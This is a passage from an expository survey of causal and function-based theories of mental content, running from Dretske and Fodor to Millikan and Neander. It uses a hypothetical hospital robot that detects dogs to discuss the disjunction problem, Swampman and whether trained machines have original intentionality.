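Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a dog is present (0.91) and the information that a delivery is due (0.91), but not that both are true, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Second, information could be lost along a chain. If D made a camera image 0.91 probable and the image made a dog 0.91 probable, D might make a dog only 0.83 probable, even though each link met the 0.9 standard. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls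 and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

Dretske expected the complaint that no instrument is this reliable. He replied that we always take some conditions as fixed when we talk about information. A voltmeter's spring might snap, but someone who reads the dial assumes that it hasn't. If every conceivable mishap counted, no signal would carry any information. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes still thought it was a mistake to require a probability of 1, but he didn't think the mistake defeated the general plan.

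### Foxes in the corridor

Suppose the hospital has a garden door that staff leave open, and foxes sometimes wander in. Dogs appear in 5% of the camera's frames, foxes in 1%, and neither in the other 94%. D comes on in 98% of the frames with a dog, 30% of those with a fox and 0.1% of the rest. In 100,000 frames, the totals are:

| In the frame | Frames | Frames with D on |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | 5,000 | 4,900 |
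| a fox | 1,000 | 300 |
| neither | 94,000 | 94 |
| all frames | 100,000 | 5,294 |

When D is on, the probability of a dog is 4,900 out of 5,294, or about 0.926. The probability of a dog or a fox is 5,200 out of 5,294, or about 0.982. The strict condition requires a probability of 1, so D carries neither piece of information.

Now suppose dirt on the lens caused all 94 other activations, and the engineers treat a clean lens as one of the fixed conditions. The probability of a dog given D rises to about 0.942, and the probability of a dog or a fox rises to 1. D now satisfies Dretske's condition, but it carries the information that a dog or a fox is in the corridor. If D also means this, then D is true when a fox sets it off, and the robot has made no mistake.

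In 1984 Fodor set out the general difficulty, now called the disjunction problem. For D to be false, something other than a dog must be able to cause it. But a theory that ties meaning to causes can always add this other cause to the meaning, which makes D true after all. Choosing the best correlation makes the problem worse, because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts. Even if the engineers improved the software until only 1% of foxes set off D, the two original probabilities would be about 0.979 for "dog" and 0.981 for "dog or fox".

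Dretske himself answered that learning fixes the meaning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's mistakes, until something in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief. The robot's case looks similar, because its engineers trained the software on labeled pictures of dogs and other things, and a fox later triggered it.

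Fodor objected that there is no moment at which a person stops learning a concept and starts simply using it. This is a fair objection for children but a weak one for the robot, whose engineers can stop training on a particular day. His other objection applies to both. Suppose the picture of a fox at dusk had appeared just before training ended. It would have triggered the symbol then too, so training had connected the symbol to dogs or foxes all along. If one replies that the teacher would have marked the response as wrong, then the meaning comes from what the teacher intended the pupil to learn, which for the robot is derived intentionality again.

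### The image on the sensor

A dog in the corridor reflects light, the lens focuses it into a pattern on the camera's sensor, and the software switches on D. The dog is only one link in this chain, so a causal theory has to explain why D means the dog and not the pattern. This is the problem of depth. It bears on the disagreement between the engineer and the colleague who documented D as "dog-shaped pattern in view", because if D means the pattern, the photograph of the Labrador makes D true.

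The requirement of high probability also gives the wrong answer here. As long as the circuits work, D comes on only when the sensor holds a pattern of the right sort, so the probability of such a pattern given D is 1, while the probability of a dog given D is only 0.926. In general, the closer a cause is to the symbol, the fewer things can go wrong in between.

Adding a second sense would not by itself settle what D means. Suppose the robot also has a microphone, and barking switches on D too. No single type of image or sound is then present every time D comes on, while dogs are usually the cause of both, which seems to favor "dog" as the meaning. But every time D comes on, there is either an image of one type or a sound of another. The theory would have to explain why D does not mean this disjunction, which is the same difficulty as with dogs and foxes.

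### Normal conditions

Stampe thought that only the causes that operate in normal conditions determine what something represents. A tree adds one ring in a normal year, so twelve rings represent twelve years, even if a drought stopped a ring from forming and made the count wrong. For the robot, normal conditions might be good light, a clean lens and a clear view. If all 300 frames in which a fox set off D came at dusk, then only dogs switch on D in normal conditions. So D means dog, and the robot mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk. The proposal also deals with faults, because dirt and short circuits are not normal.

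It does less well with questions. Someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of a dog without believing that one is nearby. The inner symbol should still mean dog, so the question must not be among the causes that give the symbol its meaning. But the question can't be excluded as abnormal, and neither can the pattern on the camera's sensor, which is there whenever the robot detects a dog in perfect light.

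The solution is incomplete even for the foxes. Stampe had mentioned that wood-boring insects might produce rings in a tree. Fodor asked why these rings should misrepresent the tree's age rather than correctly represent the insects' damage. Knowing what rings represent in normal conditions does not answer this. Similarly, D might mean dog in good light and dog-or-fox at dusk, in which case it would be true both times. Stampe needed a reason to think the meaning stays the same when conditions change.

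He also needed a way to tell which conditions are normal. Fodor's example is a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with the temperatures of the air and his body. If either temperature stays fixed, the coin tracks the other. It would be silly to insist that the coin really represents the air temperature and that a steady body temperature is merely a normal condition. Such a choice is reasonable for a thermometer, but only because people know what a thermometer is for. People also know what the robot is for, but the hospital and its engineers decided that.

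In 1984, Fodor thought that the cognitive mechanisms of animals might have natural purposes that nobody had given them, and that these purposes could define normal conditions. This had the odd consequence that a belief formed in normal conditions must be true, which he was willing to accept if the theory worked. Other philosophers later built theories in which a state's function determines its content. Fodor soon came to doubt this approach and tried to do without purposes.

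### Asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that error depends on truth in a way that truth does not depend on error, an idea he revised in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Similarly, there could be no counterfeit banknotes if there had never been real ones, but there could be real ones without counterfeits. Foxes switch on D in the robot only because they look like dogs and dogs switch it on. If dogs could not switch on D, foxes could not either, but dogs would still switch it on if the robot learned to tell foxes from dogs.

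As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything that is not an X also causes "X"s, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

Pavlov's dogs show why Fodor wanted the third condition. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too, but only because food already did. Without the third condition, salivation would seem to mean food, and salivating at the bell would be a false thought about food. But the bell could still make the trained dog salivate for a while even if food suddenly stopped doing so, so the dependence lies in the dog's history.

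The theory gives a neat answer to the disjunction problem. Anything that stopped dogs from causing D would also break the law that dogs or foxes cause D. But if the robot learned to ignore foxes, the law about dogs or foxes would fail while the law about dogs still held. The law about dogs is therefore the basic one, and D means dog. This meaning doesn't depend on how often each animal causes D. If the hospital banned dogs and only foxes set off D, D would still mean dog and would be false every time. Dretske's account could not give this result because it relies on probabilities.

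The connection between foxes and D may not depend on the connection between dogs and D in this way. Engineers could make the software ignore muzzles and pointed ears, and both animals might then stop setting off D. But they could also retrain it on relabeled pictures so that D came on for foxes and never for dogs, which would break the connection with dogs and keep the one with foxes. Fodor could object that retraining is the wrong way to break the connection because it gives D a new meaning. But he cannot rule it out for that reason, since his theory is supposed to explain meaning.

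Faults are a more serious problem. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a microelectrode in the brain could set off a symbol whether or not anything outside the brain ever did. A short circuit could do the same to D. Its effect on D would not depend on dogs at all, so D fails the second condition. An engineer or a surgeon can produce almost any physical state directly, so the theory would apply to hardly any symbol in a real brain or computer.

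The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes a person think of dogs, and presumably would not if the person's symbol had no connection with dogs. The natural explanation for this dependence is that the person understands the question and has a symbol that means dog. Several critics argued that if the dependence comes from meaning, it can't also be the source of meaning. A machine may lack the dependence altogether. If the robot had speech software that switched on D at the word "Fido", the software would still do so with the camera unplugged.

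The causal chain from dogs to D gives the clearest counterexample. Suppose that every dog in the hospital wore a costume and no longer produced the usual pattern on the sensor. Dogs would stop causing D, but the pattern would still cause it whenever it occurred. If instead the pattern stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. The link from dogs to D therefore depends on the link from the pattern to D, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions D means the pattern. Adding a microphone does not solve the problem, because the robot then has one connection through images and another through sounds. Neither depends on the other, and there may be no basic law for the rest to depend on.

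Things that nobody can tell apart raise a similar difficulty. People once classed two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, together as jade. If neither mineral could trigger a symbol unless the other could, the dependence would run both ways, and the symbol could not mean either one.

Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 uses figures like those for the corridor, but it is based on how often D comes on when a dog is there, rather than how often a dog is there when D is on. D comes on for 98% of dogs and 30% of foxes, so it means dog. The theory applies only to natural kinds such as species and chemical substances, which excludes "dog or fox", photographs and probably patterns on sensors. It depends heavily on this restriction, because the pattern on the sensor sets off D at least as reliably as dogs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possible problem,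 using the example of a child who has met few pigs but has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" If the question brings pigs to mind more reliably than real pigs do, the child's symbol might mean the question.

The encyclopedia reports that philosophers have not agreed on any way to separate the causes that fix meaning from the rest. Critics repeatedly object that the proposals rely somewhere on the notion of meaning. That is a poor record, though the proposals do not all fail on the same cases. Rupert's handles the foxes well, and the appeal to normal conditions handles most faults.

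### Numbers, unicorns and colors

Some critics doubted that any causal theory could work, however it dealt with foxes. People think about addition and negation, but these are abstract and cannot cause anything. The usual reply is that causal theories state sufficient conditions for meaning, not necessary ones, so other symbols may get their meaning in another way. This is reasonable for logic, since the robot's rule of inference limits what its arrow can mean but not what D can mean. Logical symbols might therefore get their meaning from their role in reasoning, while D gets its meaning from its causes.

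The same reply is harder to make about unicorns, because they would be physical things if they existed and exempting them seems arbitrary. One suggestion is that it could be a law that unicorns cause a certain symbol even though there are no unicorns, much as it could be a law that a certain poison kills even if nobody ever makes it. This will not work for Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed in, because laws concern kinds of things and not individuals. A better suggestion is that such thoughts combine simpler symbols. A person who thinks of a unicorn combines a symbol for a horse with one for a horn, and both horses and horns exist. A thought about Vulcan might similarly combine symbols for a planet, the Sun and a position near it.

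Robert Cummins raised a different objection in 1997. He argued that recognizing a dog requires knowing that dogs have fur, tails and four legs. A person would therefore need symbols for fur, tails and legs before dogs could cause a symbol for dog, and a causal theory can't explain how anyone acquires the first symbols. Much human knowledge may depend on earlier knowledge in this way, but it is doubtful that all recognition does. Engineers can train image-recognition software on labeled pictures without giving it any facts about dogs, and the software may use features that nobody has a word for.

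In 2013, Angela Mendelovici objected that causal theories seem to rule out errors that are always the same, because on these theories a representation is about whatever regularly causes it. Some philosophers, for example, hold that nothing really has colors. If they are right, every representation of a tomato as red is mistaken, and ripe tomatoes produce the same mistake each time. Mendelovici argues that a theory of meaning should not settle in advance whether colors exist, though she does not claim that such errors actually occur.

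She also imagines a person who represents heaviness as something a stone has in itself, wherever it is, and so infers that a stone that is hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the moon. The inference makes sense only if the person represents a property that no stone has. Marc Artiga defended function-based theories against such examples, and Mendelovici replied in 2016. A causal theorist could also say that the person's symbol stands for ordinary weight, and that the person has a separate, mistaken belief that weight is the same everywhere. That seems fair in the stone example but is less convincing for color, where the experience itself may be in error. Later critics charged more broadly that causal theories give experiences the wrong content.

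### From the shoelace to the belief

The idea that causes connect beliefs with the world has also spread outside academic philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), written for general readers interested in rationality, begins with a test that psychologists give to children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally still believes that the marble is in the basket. The truth condition of her belief is that the marble is in the basket, so her belief is false.

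The essay then traces how a person comes to know that a shoelace is untied. Sunlight bounces off the lace and enters the eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule in the retina, which leads to a nerve impulse. The visual cortex builds a picture of the scene, other areas recognize the untied lace, and the brain revises its model of the world. Yudkowsky compares beliefs to a map of a city, which will be accurate only if someone goes out to look at the buildings. One reader commented that Dretske's book had expressed much the same view.

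It is hard to dispute that the causal chain in this story explains why the belief is accurate. Without some such chain, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people were usually right about their shoelaces. But it does not follow that the chain explains what the belief means. If a state of the brain means that the lace is untied, the chain explains why that state is usually true. If the same state means only that a certain pattern of light has reached the retina, the chain explains that equally well. So the chain can explain the belief's accuracy only if the belief already has a truth condition.

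*Causal Reference* (2012), a follow-up by Yudkowsky, describes a person who finds it sometimes bright and warm outdoors and sometimes dark and cool. To explain this, the person supposes that something called "Sun" can be in state 1 or state 0. Yudkowsky asks why "Sun = 1" should be about the sun and not about an anteater in Venezuela. He answers that "Sun" is supposed to be the cause of the brightness and warmth, and anyone who traces these experiences back to their cause will arrive at the sun. State 1 corresponds to a visible sun because a visible sun has, say, a 95% chance of producing brightness.

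The account explains well how we can think about things that nobody can observe. A spaceship may travel so far away that it can never affect us again, but we can still think about it, because we saw it being built and have learned from other cases that objects don't vanish. The account explains less well why an experience is about one of its causes rather than another. Someone who traces the experience of brightness back to the sun will first reach the retina and the light, which also cause the experience.

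The probabilities also don't settle whether D means "dog" or "dog or fox". In the corridor, D comes on in 98% of frames with a dog and about 0.4% of frames without one, so it is associated with dogs. But it also comes on in about 87% of frames with a dog or a fox and 0.1% of frames with neither. Both readings fit, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one. Moreover, a person who supposes that something causes the brightness already has a thought with content. Yudkowsky may have explained how such a person comes to think about the sun in particular, but the corridor robot has made no suppositions about what causes D.

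### Theories without consciousness

None of these conditions for meaning involves consciousness. They concern causes, laws, probabilities and normal circumstances, and a machine that feels nothing could satisfy all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists assume that a purely physical system can have content that nobody has given it. Dretske thought that information existed before minds did and was "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". He thought that even thermometers and radios had traces of intentionality, and that people differ from them in how they process and use information.

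Dretske treated perceptual experience as a stage in the processing of information. Someone who glances around a room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because the experience contains far more information than the person extracts from it. On his account, a person forms a belief by picking out one piece of this information and discarding the rest. The robot's camera and software fit this description. A frame contains the dog's size, color and position, and D retains only that a dog is there. Dretske's account of how the belief gets its content does not depend on whether there is something it is like to see the dog.

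Yudkowsky likewise describes an artificial intelligence that expects a blue sky, detects a black one and corrects its belief about the time of day. He does not ask whether it is conscious. *Causal Reference* discusses consciousness only as something that statements can be about. Yudkowsky argues that if experiences had no effects on the brain, the brain could not produce meaningful statements about them.

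A successful definition of this kind would be a strong argument that D can mean dog in a robot that feels nothing. None of the definitions so far is enough to single out dogs. Adding consciousness would not obviously solve the disjunction problem, though a critic might suspect that consciousness is what the definitions lack. A nurse who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk may have the same experience a dog would have given her, and we would still have to explain why her thought is about a dog.

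## Meaning from functions given by evolution, learning or design (1984 to the present)

If damage stops a pineal gland from secreting the hormone melatonin, the gland still has that function but fails to perform it. In 1984 the American philosopher Ruth Millikan and the British philosopher David Papineau each published a theory that uses such functions to explain how thoughts can be false. Philosophers call these theories function-based, or teleosemantic. Suppose part of the nurse's visual system has the function of detecting dogs. If a fox sets it off at dusk, it has failed to perform that function, however often this happens.

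An explanation of content can't rely on anyone's intentions, so most defenders define functions by history. Roughly, a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that caused natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many defenders think learning can provide functions too, since it preserves some of an individual's responses and eliminates others.

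A function in this sense differs from the causal role that functionalists use to define a mental state. If foxes switch on D, responding to foxes is part of D's causal role, but that response can be a mistake only if D has a function.

### Signals and their users

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. Millikan's theory focuses on the users of a signal, here the beavers that dive. The signal means whatever had to be true for their response to succeed on the past occasions that led natural selection to preserve that response. Diving helped when a predator was near and wasted energy when none was, so a splash means there is danger at that place and time. The theory also applies inside a single animal, where one part of the nervous system produces a state and another part uses it.

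In 1981 Dretske had required a probability of 1, but on Millikan's theory a signal need only have been right often enough to be useful. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving and an average of 20 by staying on the surface when a predator is nearby. If p is the probability of danger after a splash, diving is the better choice when 20p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 0.05. A splash would therefore still mean danger even if nine out of ten were false alarms.

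Papineau's theory begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favored it for producing, and a belief's truth condition is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If Ann wants food and goes to the fridge, her belief is true if there is food in the fridge. But her trip also depends on her beliefs about other things, such as where the fridge is, so Papineau compares the different sets of beliefs in which a given belief occurs. Another difficulty is that even true beliefs don't guarantee success, because Ann also needs gravity and oxygen, about which she may have no beliefs.

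### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal from its visual system means.

On Millikan's theory, the user of the frog's signal is the mechanism that controls its tongue. That mechanism helped ancestral frogs only when it brought them food, so the signal means that food is present, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. This also deals with the problem of depth. The signal means food, rather than reflected light or an image on the retina, because only food nourished the frogs.

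Karen Neander, who developed her theory in the 1990s and later, thought that content depends on what selection favored the visual system for responding to. A frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favored them for detecting it. They are sensitive to size, darkness and movement. In simplified form, her theory is that a perceptual state R means that C is present if two conditions hold:

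1. Selection favored the system because it produced R in response to C.
2. If selection also favored responses to something closer, such as light reflected from C, it did so because responding to the light was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition is her answer to the problem of depth. Nicholas Agar and Manolo Martínez made two further proposals, and the four theories compare as follows:

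| Theory | What the frog's signal means | When a pellet triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food is here | false |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving is here | true |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food is here | false |
| Martínez | a fly is here | false |

Neander's theory allows for some error, though it may seem to allow too little. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. The signal in the frog's brain is then false, because these are not the small, dark, moving things it represents.

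Millikan's theory has the opposite problem: it may give the signal too much content. A fly helped a frog only if it carried no infection and no crow was standing nearby, but it seems implausible that the signal means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the light reaching the frog's eye carries no information about infections or crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of indicating them. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer of the signal can detect, which brings her theory closer to Neander's.

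In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a case that separates the two theories more clearly. The kimu are color-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state and climb a hill every dawn to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, while on Neander's theory the state means red, which is the more natural result.

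*How Frogs See the World* proposes to settle such disputes by asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behavior, rather than by intuition. Neander has a good case on that test for early vision, because vision scientists generally hold that animals represent surface features before they represent anything behind those features. Philosophers still disagree about the frog. *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) defends a version of the function-based theory that combines causes with behavior.

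Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, thought that where more than one description of a function is well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct. For example, many animals have a detector for shapes that are symmetrical around a vertical axis. In nature, such a shape is usually another animal facing the viewer, so one could say that the detector signals "someone is looking at you", "predator", or just "symmetry".

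Suppose that D in the corridor robot has a function and that the braking routine uses it. If the point of braking is to avoid hitting animals, Millikan's approach suggests that D means an animal is in the way, so a fox makes it true and the photograph makes it false. Neander's approach suggests that D means something dog-shaped is ahead, which is true of the photograph and perhaps of the fox. Under both theories, the robot can make mistakes, but neither straightforwardly gives the engineers' reading, "dog".

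### Learning to press the bar

Dretske came to think that his 1981 theory also had to appeal to functions. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so downward, into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets seem to give a false signal in this case if their function is to indicate mud without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's evolution seemed to fit both descriptions, so Dretske turned to functions acquired through learning.

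In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he described how a state could get its content in this way. Stich illustrates the theory with a rat in a box that contains a light and a bar:

1. A state C in the rat's visual system indicates that the light is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
2. Pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on. Through conditioning, C comes to cause pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light.
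3. C has now acquired the function of indicating the light. Since it also guides movement, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

If a fault in the rat's visual system later triggers C in the dark, C is false, because it has failed to perform the function it acquired through learning.

The theory was also meant to explain how content can affect behavior. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's description of a common view among materialists, that an inner state's meaning does not help to explain what the state does. D illustrates this view, since its voltage would stop the wheels whatever D meant. Dretske answers by separating why the rat presses the bar now from why C causes pressing rather than grooming or sleep. The rat presses now because C has just occurred. C causes pressing because C indicated the light while the rat was learning. So what C indicated is part of the reason the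 rat behaves as it does.

This works better for the rat than for a robot that an engineer has programmed to brake when D is on. In the robot, D is connected to the brakes because of what the engineer thought D would indicate. Even for the rat the answer is incomplete. C acquires its function only once learning has recruited it, so the function can't explain why learning recruited it. The earlier correlation with the light explains that, but a correlation, unlike a belief, can't be false. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails but points toward a better theory.

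### Dretske on machines

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Dretske sided with Searle. He wrote that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked something essential to rational agents, because they had no access to what their symbols represented. In a passage Dennett quotes, he argued that the meaning of the symbols is irrelevant to what the machine is doing unless that meaning is independent of people's purposes. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he added that symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

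Dennett objected, much as he had to Searle, that a state can mean something for an animal even if the animal cannot know that it does. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. The eggs would hatch into rivals for food, but the chick presumably does not know this.

Dretske was more open to machine thought than the 1985 paper suggests. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, present him as accepting Searle's point about programs and asking what one must add to a program to get meaning. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2009) compares an explanation of thought to a recipe. Just as a recipe for candy can't include candy, a recipe for thought can't include interpretations, even other people's. So engineers can't give a robot thoughts of its own just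 by deciding what its symbols mean. But in a letter to Dennett he wrote, "I think we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality". He denied only that the artifact could have it at the moment of its creation.

### Three ways to build D

Suppose first that an engineer writes the rule for D by hand, so that D comes on when the image contains a muzzle, a tail and four legs. Neander's definition of biological function mentions only organisms and their ancestors, so it gives D no function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) allows an item to take a function from whatever produced it, so D could take one from the engineer's intention to detect dogs. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory also allows functions that come from design. For Dretske, a function that came from the engineer would be only an assigned function. On all these views, any content D has can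 be considered borrowed, because it would have been different if the engineer had wanted something else.

Dennett gives an example of how easily such content can change. A vending machine built to accept American quarters is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. If the local Pepsi franchise chooses the machine because it detects balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed. Accepting an American quarter is then a mistake. The content of the corridor robot's states could change in the same way if a wildlife park bought it to watch for foxes.

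In the second robot, D is the output of a neural network, and nobody writes a rule for it. A training program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until D comes on for pictures that people have labeled "dog" and stays off for the rest. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which is mainly about language models, treats training as artificial selection that gives functions to a network's connections. It also notes that, unlike random mutation, training changes the connections in whichever direction reduces error. This difference seems unimportant, since conditioning doesn't change a rat at random either.

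The labels are a bigger problem, because they mean that a teacher set the standard of success, as in Dretske's example of the child learning about birds. Dretske could therefore say that D still has only an assigned function. D also fails his 1988 conditions, because it had no control over movement during training. The engineers connected it to the brakes afterward.

It is also unclear whether training made D about dogs or about pictures of dogs. The network never encountered a dog, only pictures, and it succeeded whenever it matched a label. One could therefore say that D's function is to respond to pictures of dogs, in which case the life-size photograph of the Labrador makes D true. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, similarly applies Millikan's theory to a program that turns words into lists of numbers, and concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which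 words appear. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise doubts that training a language model to predict text gives it functions that involve the world. The robot has a stronger claim to such functions than a language model, because cameras and real dogs produced its pictures, but training alone does not determine whether D is about the dogs or the pictures.

The third robot learns from its own successes and failures. At first, none of its many visual states is connected to the brakes. It loses 20 points for hitting an animal and 1 for stopping needlessly, and a learning program strengthens whichever connections reduce the loss. One state tends to come on when dogs are ahead, so it comes to control the brakes. This case is very close to the rat's. The robot loses a point when it stops for the photograph, so stopping there is an error by its own record. But it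 also loses 20 points for hitting a fox. If foxes were among the animals it met, the state probably means "animal ahead" and not "dog". If it met only dogs, both readings fit its history, and a version of the disjunction problem remains.

One might object that this robot's purposes are borrowed too, since the engineers chose the 20 and the 1. Dennett imagines a robot built to protect its owner's sleeping body until 2401, which has to make its own plans, find energy and deal with other robots. If its purposes are borrowed because it was built to serve its owner, he argues, so are ours, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. The comparison is inexact because genes and natural selection have no intentions, so unlike the robot, we did not get our purposes from anyone else's thoughts.

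Still, having purposes that come from someone else is different from having states whose meaning depends on someone else's interpretation. A breeder may produce a sheepdog solely for herding, but the dog's perception of a sheep does not depend on how the breeder interprets it. The third robot's engineers might never have thought about the state that controls its brakes, and might be surprised to discover that it responds to foxes. If learning can give states content at all, this robot has the best claim to original intentionality.

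### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact replica of him, known as Swampman. The replica talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection, learning or design. On the standard function-based theories, his states therefore have no functions and no content, so he has no beliefs. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts function-based ideas to AI systems, calls the lack of content in such a case "an arguably bad result".

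Millikan and Neander replied that the intuition is mistaken. If water is H₂O, there could never have been water without H₂O, even though it was natural in 1700 to think there could. If beliefs are states with a certain kind of history, a Swampman with beliefs is equally impossible. Papineau instead said that his theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman doesn't refute it. Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that if beliefs could exist without any history of selection, such a history cannot be what beliefs are.

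Other philosophers dropped the requirement that a function must have a history. Bence Nanay proposed that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which Swampman's traits could do as soon as he exists. Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that all theories of this kind face a dilemma. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* makes the less drastic suggestion that Swampman's thoughts start out meaningless but soon gain meaning as his brain adjusts them to his surroundings. Dretske had said something similar about machines that learn.

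*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the Swampman case to ask whether an AI system needs the right history for its states to have meaning, or whether learning, design and its present organization could be enough. An accidental duplicate of the corridor robot would be a Swampman, but an ordinary copy of a trained robot is not, because engineers copied it from a machine that had a history. Denying that the duplicate's D means anything seems less shocking than denying that Swampman has beliefs, even though the duplicate would stop for dogs as reliably as the original.

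Consciousness may explain much of the difference. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on their present physical state. If so, Swampman has experiences. If he has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that state has content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on a person's present state, while Neander and Papineau denied that having experiences requires having content. The corridor robot has no experiences, so this argument cannot show that its accidental duplicate has thoughts.

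### Whether a function is enough

The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that function-based theories make representation too common. Many of them imply that plants and bacteria represent things, although biologists can explain what these organisms do without mentioning representation. Some defenders of the theories accept this implication. Schulte has suggested adding a requirement that a sensory system can track a constant feature while its input varies, as when people see an approaching dog as staying the same size. This requirement does not include consciousness, and a robot with suitable software could meet it.

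*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the related criticism that function-based theories explain what a state means within a system that already uses states with content, but not how such a system first comes about. If this is right, the robot's training may explain why D would mean dog and not fox, but only if the robot is already the kind of system whose states mean something.

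## What a reasoner has that a thermostat lacks (1956 to 2014)

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that people could correctly ascribe beliefs to very simple machines. McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinions about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

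McCarthy admitted that the example was partly a provocation, but he seriously argued that talk of beliefs can express what people know about a machine and help them repair it. When it became too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

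Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He held that any theory that denies this is false, and that if McCarthy were right, "the mind is everywhere" and nobody could learn from artificial intelligence what distinguishes minds from livers. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. He also exaggerated a little, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars, which are much more complex than thermostats. But he was right that a plumber can find it useful to say a thermostat has beliefs even if it doesn't have them in the sense that the plumber does.

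A position between these two is that a state can have content without being a thought. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, it registers that the room is too hot, and on a function-based theory this state is false. One can accept that without concluding that the thermostat thinks. The corridor robot's symbol D could also have content because of its causes or its function and still not be a thought. Philosophers have proposed several things that a thought needs besides content.

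For comparison, suppose a more capable robot has a heat sensor as well as a camera, and its symbols have parts. When the camera's software detects a dog, the robot writes DOG(corridor), and from a stored rule that dogs are warm it derives WARM(corridor). If the heat sensor finds nothing warm there, the program deletes both strings and writes PICTURE(corridor). This robot stops when it encounters the photograph of the Labrador, corrects itself and drives on.

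### The parrot and the reporter

A trained parrot and a person with good eyesight can both reliably say "That's red" when they see something red. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compares the parrot with a thermostat and with a piece of iron, which sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Unlike the parrot, the thermostat and the iron, the person knows that "That's red" rules out "That's green", follows from "That's scarlet" and implies "That's colored".

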